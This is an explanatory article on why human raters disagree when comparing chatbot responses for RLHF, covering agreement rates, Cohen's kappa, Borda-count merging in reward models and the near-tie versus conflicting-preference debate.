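# Near-tied response pairs and apparent disagreement among raters

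## How raters compare responses and how agreement is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of what the models write. A rater, whom the developer pays or recruits, reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices and train their models towards the kind of response that raters tend to choose. Two raters often choose differently between the same two responses. They did so on roughly a quarter to more than a third of the comparisons in the best-known early datasets, and researchers still dispute why. The two responses may be almost equally good, so that a rater who has to pick one chooses almost at random. Raters may also want different things from a chatbot, or have no settled view that they would repeat a week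 later.

### The comparison task

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several versions of a language model, along with the one the post's author had written. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so a single model can produce many different responses to one prompt, and both responses in a pair may come from the same model. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. Then they read the post and indicated which summary conveyed it better.

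The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two summaries' scores matches the log odds that a rater will prefer the first to the second; equal scores mean even odds. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing model to write summaries that score highly. Because the reward model's training data contain only the raters' choices, a pair on which every rater wavers, choosing one summary seven times in ten, can push the scores in the same direction and by the same amount as a pair on which seven raters firmly prefer one summary and three firmly prefer the other.

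Later projects varied this procedure. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), each rater ranked between four and nine responses at once. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had raters converse with a model that offered two responses at every turn. Raters asking for help chose the more helpful and honest response, while those trying to provoke bad behavior chose the more harmful one.

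In both OpenAI projects, only one rater judged most response pairs. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. Stiennon and colleagues wanted judgments on as many pairs as possible, so they drew only 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. An agreement rate from such a project covers only the pairs that several people judged, so any disagreement over the rest goes undetected.

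### Answer formats

The simplest format is the forced choice, in which the rater must pick the better response. Other formats add a tie option or ask for a strength rating, which records how much better the chosen response is. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on this kind of training, describes two such scales, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a scale of the first kind, running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Raters in the summarization project marked their confidence on a nine-point scale.

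Developers usually discard most of this detail before training by reducing each comparison to a winner and a loser, as Lambert notes. The InstructGPT team encouraged raters to mark ties, then dropped the ties from the reward model's data. Bai and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which a rater expressed more than the weakest available preference, and gave them all equal weight.

The format also affects what counts as a disagreement. If two raters both find a pair of responses about equal, a forced choice will make them disagree about half the time, because each has to pick one. With a tie option, they can both answer "tie" and agree. If one answers "tie" and the other sees a slight advantage for A, the researcher has to decide whether to count that as a disagreement.

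How ties are counted can change the agreement rate substantially. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions and could call a tie. On the first question of each conversation, two raters agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as a separate answer, and 81% of the time when ties were dropped from the same data. The first rate is based on 721 comparisons between raters and the second on 479. These figures imply that when at least one of two raters called a tie, the other did too in only a little over a quarter of cases, so raters evidently differ over what counts as a tie as well as over which response is better.

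AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people, show the same effect more strongly. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two AI judges agreed on 30.5% of one set of comparisons when a tie from one and a win from the other counted as a disagreement, and on 86.5% of the same set when only opposite winners did. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the judge nor the speakers called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. The paper concludes that they disagree only about what counts as a tie, which is a little too strong, since they picked opposite winners in the other 7 to 12% of those comparisons.

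How often raters choose a tie also depends on the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual set of 2,205 response comparisons, ties made up 13.8% of judgments of overall quality and 94.6% of judgments of safety, presumably because neither response was unsafe in most pairs.

### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the share of response pairs on which two raters make the same choice, and the disagreement rate is the remainder. Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 response pairs in a forced choice, with these results:

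| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so the agreement rate is 70% and the disagreement rate 30%.

Some of this agreement would have come about if neither had read a word. If Ana chose A at random 60% of the time and Ben did so 50% of the time, both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. They would agree on half the pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, is the observed agreement above this level divided by the most that could lie above it:

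κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. When both raters choose each of two answers about half the time, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, the three pairs of raters agreed on 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6% of response pairs, with kappas of 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23. An agreement rate of 61% is therefore only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

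Chance agreement depends on the number of possible answers. Two raters who pick at random between two equally likely answers agree 50% of the time (2 × ½ × ½). With three equally likely answers, they agree about 33% of the time (3 × ⅓ × ⅓). *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives this as one reason why agreement rates that are not corrected for chance are not comparable across studies. An agreement rate of 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 with two equally likely answers and about 0.45 with three.

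The two MT-bench figures still differ after correction for chance. With these idealized chance levels, the 63% becomes about 0.45 and the 81% becomes 0.62. Dropping the ties changed the chance level and also removed the comparisons on which the raters had agreed least.

Raters rarely use all answers equally often, and uneven use raises the agreement expected by chance. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two AI graders sorted 784 answers into three categories and agreed on 87.0% of them. Equal use of the categories would have put chance agreement at 33%, but the graders' actual use put it at 40.9%, giving a kappa of 0.78. When raters choose one answer most of the time, even a high agreement rate can be no better than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that if two raters each give the same one of two labels 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5%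 of items by chance. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checking test materials agreed on 97.75% of their judgments, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. The safety question in *PRIMEAPE* would have the same problem, since two raters who answered "tie" at random 94.6% of the time would agree on about nine pairs in ten.

For ratings of preference strength, a weighted kappa penalizes a large difference between two ratings more than a small one. Under quadratic weights on a five-point scale, "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" carries a quarter of the penalty of "A much better" against "B much better". In a forced choice, both disagreements would count the same. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 in each of its subsets. These values look far better than any in the forced-choice literature,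 partly because of the weighting. Nvidia had also removed outlying ratings and the samples with high disagreement.

### The rates that started the debate

The most commonly quoted figures come from three projects between 2020 and 2022. In the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and on 73% (±2 points, one standard error) in the main evaluations. On a subset that the researchers had judged heavily themselves, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4) and with the raters 77% of the time (±2). Hired raters thus agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, which counts against carelessness as the main explanation for disagreement. For the comparisons with researchers, Stiennon and colleagues excluded every pair on which either person expressed indifference,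 so chance agreement was 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5). A second group, whose choices did not enter the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3), even though OpenAI had screened only the first group, partly for agreement with its researchers' own rankings.

The lowest of the well-known figures is Anthropic's, at about 63%. It measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters they hired, not agreement among the raters. Bai and colleagues called it poor next to OpenAI's results. They had selected raters for the quality of their writing in conversation, without filtering for agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The figure also rests on only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample because their reward model did several points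 worse on them than on the full test set. However, the dataset left out the raters' weakest preferences, so pairs that a rater marked as nearly equal cannot explain the whole shortfall.

Newer datasets fall on both sides of this range. The three pairings of raters in *AttuneBench* agreed on 57.6% of response pairs on average. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 comparisons, even though its raters could also answer "tie", which lowers the agreement expected by chance. The choice of response pairs can also affect the agreement rate. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. It deliberately kept pairs of strong reports and avoided obvious mismatches, which makes high agreement harder to reach.

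An agreement rate of about 70% could have several causes. The pairs could be near-ties, in which each rater sees almost no difference between the responses. Raters could also have conflicting preferences. Where raters agreed barely more often than chance, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) points to differences in how people weigh qualities such as empathy and engagement. Or the raters' answers could be unstable or confused. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they chose the same side only 68.0% of the time, which is no more often than many pairs of strangers agree. An agreement rate between different people cannot by itself distinguish these causes, so *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats disagreement between raters and a rater's disagreement with their own earlier answer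 as separate quantities.

The answer matters because developers commonly fit one reward model to everyone's choices. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), this step determines which interpretations remain visible to the trained system, so conflicting wishes may be merged without anyone having decided how to weigh them. The answer also matters for the written guidelines that developers give their raters. If raters who follow the same guidelines keep disagreeing, the guidelines may leave the question open and the raters may be settling it themselves.

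## The view that low agreement shows conflicting preferences

One interpretation of these rates is that raters disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, so no single score for each response can satisfy them all. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) present this view in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses. They classify the inability of one reward function to represent a diverse society as a fundamental weakness, meaning one that can only be overcome by using a different method.

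The survey treats published agreement rates as evidence of conflicting preferences. It cites rates of 63% to 77% from Stiennon, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues, along with a 2018 study that found distinct clusters of human feedback, and concludes that fitting one reward model to such varied people is a misconceived task. Elsewhere, it lists mistakes from haste or inattention as a separate weakness that better procedures could reduce. It does not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from diversity, though both would lower an agreement rate.

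Casper and colleagues also noted that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old, while 68% of the raters Anthropic hired were white. If these people's choices express their values, hiring decisions helped determine whose values the chatbots would reflect.

Some researchers still hold this view. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute disagreement among qualified raters to systematic differences in how people define problems, interpret evidence and apply values, and not simply to noise. They cite earlier research for this claim but do not test it. The judgments in their training data came from an AI model playing randomly chosen personas.

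### How training merges raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how training handles such differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but the term covers more than raters' values. It also includes random errors of judgment and differences in instructions, as when some raters are asked to look for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

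"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a standard reward model merges choices across hidden context by a voting rule called the Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data the model is trained on. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The reward model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts.

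An invented example shows how an objection can get lost. A user asks how to lose weight quickly, and there are three possible responses: a strict calorie plan, general advice on diet and exercise, and a recommendation to see a doctor. Most raters find all three acceptable and slightly prefer the more specific ones. A fifth of the raters have had an eating disorder and consider the calorie plan dangerous. Their private scores, from 0 to 10, are as follows:

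| | Calorie plan | General advice | See a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80% of raters) | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Minority (20% of raters) | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Average score | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The raters never report these scores. They only choose between responses, and 80% of them choose the calorie plan over each alternative, which gives it a Borda count of 0.8. General advice wins 20% of the choices against the calorie plan and all of them against the doctor, for a count of 0.6. The reward model therefore ranks the calorie plan first, although general advice has the highest average score. Suppose instead that the minority disliked the calorie plan only mildly and gave it a 6. The choices don't show whether a dislike is mild or serious, so they and the Borda counts would stay the same, but the calorie plan would now have the highest average score, 7.6.

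Casper and colleagues' statement that "the majority wins" is true of a single pair but not always of a larger set. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue above red and red above green, and the other two rank red above green and green above blue. Counting wins over all pairs, a method known as the Borda count, gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though most people prefer blue to either alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. They add that many developers reduce several raters' choices on a pair to a majority vote before training. This instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, so blue would come first.

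The Borda result holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Merging is also not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters differ from the average only through random error, with the same spread for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average scores. Merging causes harm when the differences between raters depend on the response, as in the weight-loss example.

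In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the merged reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" and calculate how badly real users can fare. They assume that people choose the better response more reliably the larger its advantage. If people would choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, their formula implies that, for some populations, any method that collects one comparison per user achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average benefit. This is a worst case, and real populations may fare much better.

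Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that merging conflicting preferences can make a reward model worse. They used Anthropic's early dataset, in which some comparisons concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, and one trained on both kinds did so for 25.1%. The preferences in this dataset were known to conflict because the developers had asked raters for different things. When raters disagree under the same instructions, conflicting preferences are only one possible explanation.

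### The step that an agreement rate cannot support

The argument from low agreement to conflicting preferences, and from there to a political problem, has four steps:

1. Raters often choose differently between the same two responses.
2. They do so because they hold stable, opposed preferences, which follow a pattern across prompts or groups of people.
3. Training merges their choices into one score per response, by a rule close to the Borda count.
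4. A developer who trains on these choices therefore settles a conflict among people whom nobody chose as representatives.

The published agreement rates establish that raters disagree, and the Borda theorem describes how their preferences are merged. But an agreement rate alone cannot show that the disagreement is stable or patterned. The 72% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported could arise in at least three ways. Raters might hold firm views, with 83% preferring one response and 17% the other on every pair. They might all lean the same way but waver, each choosing the favored response 83% of the time. Or they might all agree on 44% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Preferences conflict only in the first case.

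*What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is persistent. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point that when each rater makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent cannot be distinguished from one split evenly between strong, opposed preferences.

Response times might supply some of the missing information, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under a standard psychological model of decisions, response times can be used to recover the average strength of preference even if each anonymous rater chooses only once. The method was tested on simulated data and on people's choices between rewards received at different times,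 not on chatbot responses. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

### Differences between groups of raters

If disagreement follows raters' backgrounds, indifference and carelessness cannot explain all of it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities. After adjustment for other traits, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages presumably refer to the odds of a higher rating, not to points on the five-point scale.

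People within each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings among men, women, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and white participants alike. Gender, politics and ethnicity leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences among raters of AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and asked them how harmful they found 1,000 images. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. Both differences are statistically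 significant but modest, even though the researchers had favored images that divided earlier safety raters. Combinations of traits sometimes mattered more. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as with other raters, while for most groups the ratio was close to 1.

Both studies collected ratings of single items, and people who rate items differently may still make the same choices between them. If men find every response a little less toxic than women do, the two groups can still pick the same winner from every pair. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) came closer to the training task by collecting comparisons. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous chatbots at once, then chose a winner or called a tie. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall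 rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

This is better evidence of conflicting preferences, because the participants were making choices. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places.

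### Conflicts of value and conflicts of taste

Raters can hold firm, opposed preferences about how long an answer should be, or about what a chatbot should do for a suicidal user. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) documented a conflict over values. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities. Their inter-rater reliability was poor on every quality, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about those concerning attention disorders.

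In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different clinical priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response would lead a person to close the chat and not try again. The third gave high marks for acknowledging limits only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on that quality, a pattern that random error could hardly produce.

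Some of this conflict would disappear in a forced choice, because a rater who gives nearly every response the same low mark for acknowledging limits has no reason to prefer either response in a pair on that criterion. But the psychiatrist most concerned with harm and the one most concerned with engagement could well choose differently between a cautious, cold response and a warm, riskier one. The study had only three raters, so it shows that such conflicts exist among experts but not how common they are.

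In everyday conversations, people seem to have more definite views about style than about safety. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues judged 65% of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 17 to 20% a tie on communication style. Safety may not have come up, since participants chose their own topics and mostly asked for information. If so, conflicts in ordinary preference data probably concern style more often than ethics.

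Differences in taste need not follow demographic lines. *HumT DumT* (2025), an analysis of how human-like chatbots sound, found that people tended to prefer the less human-like response. In PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' backgrounds, this preference did not vary significantly with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Individuals may still differ in ways these categories miss.

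Developers can often accommodate conflicting tastes. If half of users want one paragraph and half want two pages, a one-page compromise may please nobody, but each user can ask for something shorter or longer without affecting anyone else. Conflicts over values are harder to settle this way, since a user in crisis who tells a chatbot to drop its warnings may be someone who needs them. Someone has to decide which standard applies, and averaging the ratings does not avoid that decision. Jafari and colleagues point out that the average of the psychiatrists' ratings matches no psychiatrist's judgment.

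A recorded choice does not show which kind of conflict is behind it. One rater may choose the longer response because they like detail, and another may choose it because the shorter one left out a warning.

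## The view that low agreement comes from near-ties

Raters can also choose differently without wanting different things. The argument that near-ties explain low agreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many response pairs contain two samples from the same model, or from closely related models.
2. Such responses often differ little in quality.
3. A rater who has to choose between nearly equal responses picks almost at random.
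4. Raters will therefore split on many pairs, even if they all want the same thing from a chatbot.

If the argument is right, a split vote does not raise the question of whose values should win, because all the raters think neither response is much better. A reward model that gives the two responses nearly equal scores would then represent their shared view correctly.

### Evidence for the premises

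The share of pairs that come from a single model varies between projects. Stiennon and colleagues used about 47,000 comparisons for the third version of their reward model. About 35% of these paired two summaries from the same model, and another 14% paired summaries from related models. The other half compared a model's summary with the post author's own.

In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), raters picked the best of four texts. The project relied more heavily on responses from one model, and the researchers expected this to cause disagreement, warning that similar texts produce significant disagreement even among raters who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent. When the researchers judged a sample of the questions themselves, two of them made the same choice 62% of the time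 for story continuations and 61% for summaries, compared with 25% for random picks. The researchers had designed the task, so their disagreement is unlikely to have come from misunderstanding it.

Hired raters agreed with one another on only 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries. They saw the same texts as the researchers, so similarity between the texts alone cannot explain why the raters agreed so much less than the researchers did. The raters may have taken less care or missed differences that the researchers noticed. Whether a pair is a near-tie depends on the rater as well as on the responses.

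Data from raters who could call a tie give some support to the idea that evenly matched responses leave raters undecided. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that raters called more ties when the two models were closer in overall strength, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the average margin. Yet even among the most evenly matched models, the median tie rate was only 21.1%, and most votes still named a winner. These margins are averages over many raters and prompts, so two models can be evenly matched overall when each is clearly better on half the prompts.

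Raters who see a near-tie may not pick at random. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices improved their reward model less than confident ones, but that leaving them out made it worse. Purely random choices would not have been worth keeping. Raters may also break ties in the same way. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their raters checked whether a summary copied sentences from the original, as a quick test of accuracy. Two raters who use the same shortcut will tend to agree on a pair even if neither notices a difference in quality, so some near-ties may produce agreement.

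Some developers treat weak preferences as a sign that the responses are alike. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its language models, describes rating the strength of each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained its reward model on pairs with either of the two stronger ratings and discarded pairs with "similar responses". The two responses in each pair came from different models, so responses can apparently be hard to tell apart even when they don't share a source.

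*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. In this study of long research reports by six AI systems, two of five experts judged each comparison between reports. As the near-tie argument predicts, the two experts agreed less often when the reports came from the two highest-ranked systems (55.3% of the time) than when they came from the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked (73.1%).

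The experts could call a tie, and in many of their disagreements one expert called a tie while the other named a winner. Counting these cases more leniently raised overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Hwang and colleagues say the lenient rule gave these cases half credit, but half credit could have raised agreement to 77.5% at most. Even if these cases received full credit, the experts named opposite winners in only about 17% of comparisons.

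Hwang and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of the disagreement to different ideas of quality. One expert's overall choices most closely followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Near-ties could still contribute to the disagreement, because differences in weighting can change which report an expert chooses when the two are close overall, but not when one is better in every respect.

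### Gooding and Mansoor's experiment

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give the fullest statement of the near-tie view in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call the gap in quality between two responses the "quality differential" and argue that agreement depends heavily on it. They compare the task to judging two imitations of the Mona Lisa, where people should agree more readily if one is clearly worse.

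Their main examples are two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, each of which received 22 votes. In one pair, both summaries are about whether the writer should spend a road trip revisiting childhood places or seeing new ones, and the vote was 11 to 11. The other pair is about a relationship with a married man. One summary says that he is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the writer's friends disapprove. The other leaves out the separation and garbles the part about the friends. All 22 votes went to the first, clearer summary.

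Gooding and Mansoor then asked which kind of pair is more useful for training. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the pairs that more than one rater had judged. The first set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, the second those with the lowest, the third a balanced range of agreement levels, and the fourth a random sample. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

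The reward model trained on low-agreement pairs learned most slowly and ended up the least accurate. The most accurate was the one trained on a range of agreement levels, ahead of the one trained only on high-agreement pairs. The training sets also affected which qualities the reward models rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared their scores with experts' ratings of a separate collection of news summaries, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 no relation:

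| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor then used the four reward models to train a small summarizer. The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels again gave the best results, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs gave the worst, measured by word overlap with human-written summaries. They conclude that developers should not simply maximize agreement, because a reward model may learn only superficial signs of quality from pairs with an obvious winner. They suggest producing the easy pairs automatically and reserving human raters for the hard ones. A developer who followed this advice would get a lower agreement rate even if raters' preferences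 stayed the same.

The experiment covers only summarization. The random sample also closely resembled the set with a range of agreement levels, so comparing the two provides little evidence. A larger problem for the near-tie argument is that Gooding and Mansoor did not measure the difference in quality separately from the votes. They inferred from high agreement that one summary was much better, then cited that difference as the reason for the agreement.

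The poor result from low-agreement pairs does not show that the raters were indifferent, either. If 11 raters firmly prefer one summary and 11 firmly prefer the other, the recorded choice depends on who judged the pair, and a reward model without information about the raters learns no more from it than from a coin toss. Raters could have firm preferences even between the road-trip summaries. One is shorter and the other includes a question about the best route, so raters who value brevity could prefer the first and those who value detail could prefer the second.

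### How many near-ties a 73% agreement rate requires

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes it possible to calculate how agreement depends on the margin. It is the same model that developers commonly use to train reward models. If a rater's margin in favor of response A is m, the probability that the rater chooses A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

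The probability p of choosing the better response is 50% when the margin is zero and approaches 100% as the margin grows. The argument doesn't depend on the exact curve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes only that p never falls as the margin grows, and treats the Bradley-Terry curve as a special case.

Suppose that two raters have the same margin and choose independently. They both choose A with probability p × p, and both choose B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Their agreement rate is therefore

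agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Margin for each rater | Chance of choosing the better response | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.65 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Agreement rises slowly at first as raters become more likely to choose the better response. Raters who choose it 62% of the time agree only 53% of the time, so agreement on a pair can be close to chance even if the pair isn't an exact tie.

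The calculation also works in reverse. The rate of about 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their main group of raters gives

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

If every pair had the same margin, a disagreement rate of 27% would mean that each rater chose the favored response 84% of the time and the other response only 16% of the time. The disagreement rate is higher than 16% because two raters disagree whenever exactly one of them chooses the less favored response.

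Real pairs do not all have the same margin, as Gooding and Mansoor's examples show. If all raters chose the favored summary 84% of the time, 22 of them would vote unanimously for it about 2% of the time and split 11 to 11 about once in 5,500 votes. A more realistic model treats the data as a mixture of clear pairs and pure ties. Let t be the share of pure ties, on which raters agree 50% of the time, and c the agreement rate on clear pairs. Then

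0.73 = (1 − t) × c + t × 0.50

t = (c − 0.73) / (c − 0.50)

| Assumed agreement on clear pairs | Share of pure ties needed for 73% overall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 85% | 34% |
| 81% | 26% |
| 73% | 0% |

If raters agree on 95% of clear pairs, almost half of all pairs must be ties. If they agree on 81%, as raters in the MT-bench study did when neither called a tie, only about a quarter must be ties. We can't tell from the overall rate which assumption is right, but it implies that at most 54% of pairs are pure ties, even if raters agree perfectly on all the others.

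Near-ties seem less convincing as a full explanation of Anthropic's 63% agreement rate. By the same calculation, 71% of pairs would have to be ties if agreement on clear pairs were 95%, and 58% if it were 81%, even though the dataset left out the raters' weakest preferences.

### Why the same numbers fit conflicting preferences

The mixture calculation assumes that pairs with 50% agreement are ties. Balanced conflict produces the same rate. Suppose that everyone is indifferent about one pair, while half of all raters strongly prefer each response in another. If 22 raters drawn at random from a large population judge both pairs, the results look like this:

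| | Everyone is indifferent | Half strongly prefer each response |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin over raters | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement rate between two raters | 50% | 50% |
| Expected vote | 11 to 11 | 11 to 11 |
| Chance of an exact 11–11 split | 17% | 17% |

Collecting more votes will not distinguish the two pairs, because both would still split almost evenly with 22,000 raters. Every calculation in the previous section therefore works equally well with conflict in place of ties. If raters agree on 95% of clear pairs, the other 49% of pairs could be ones on which everyone is indifferent, ones on which strong preferences divide people evenly, or any mix of the two.

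*What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves this for forced choices by anonymous raters. It adds that an even vote can also come from raters who are all alike and never see a tie, but whose preference changes from one occasion to the next. No statistical test on such votes can reliably tell any two of these cases apart, because it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

Even when a vote is lopsided, many raters may consider the two responses tied. If 84% of raters choose A, up to 32% of all raters could be indifferent, with half of them choosing A by chance, while the other 68% firmly prefer A. The vote would be the same if nobody were indifferent and 84% firmly preferred A while 16% firmly preferred B.

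The Bradley-Terry formula does not show that low agreement comes from near-ties, because it can hold even when every rater is consistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives it by assuming that each rater has a fixed personal bias towards or against each response and always chooses the one that seems better to them. Chance enters only through which rater judges the pair. If the differences in bias follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the share of raters who choose A is exactly 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m is now the difference between the responses before any rater's bias is added. When m is zero, the responses are tied on average, but half of the raters still prefer one or the other by a margin of more than 1.1.

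Such ties can arise when responses have different strengths. Suppose summary A scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for coverage, and summary B scores 5 for accuracy and 9 for coverage. A rater who weights the two equally gives each summary 7 and is indifferent. A rater who gives accuracy three times as much weight as coverage gives A 8 and B 6, and a rater with the opposite weights gives A 6 and B 8. If raters are split evenly between these two unequal weightings, the average margin is zero even though every rater prefers one of the summaries.

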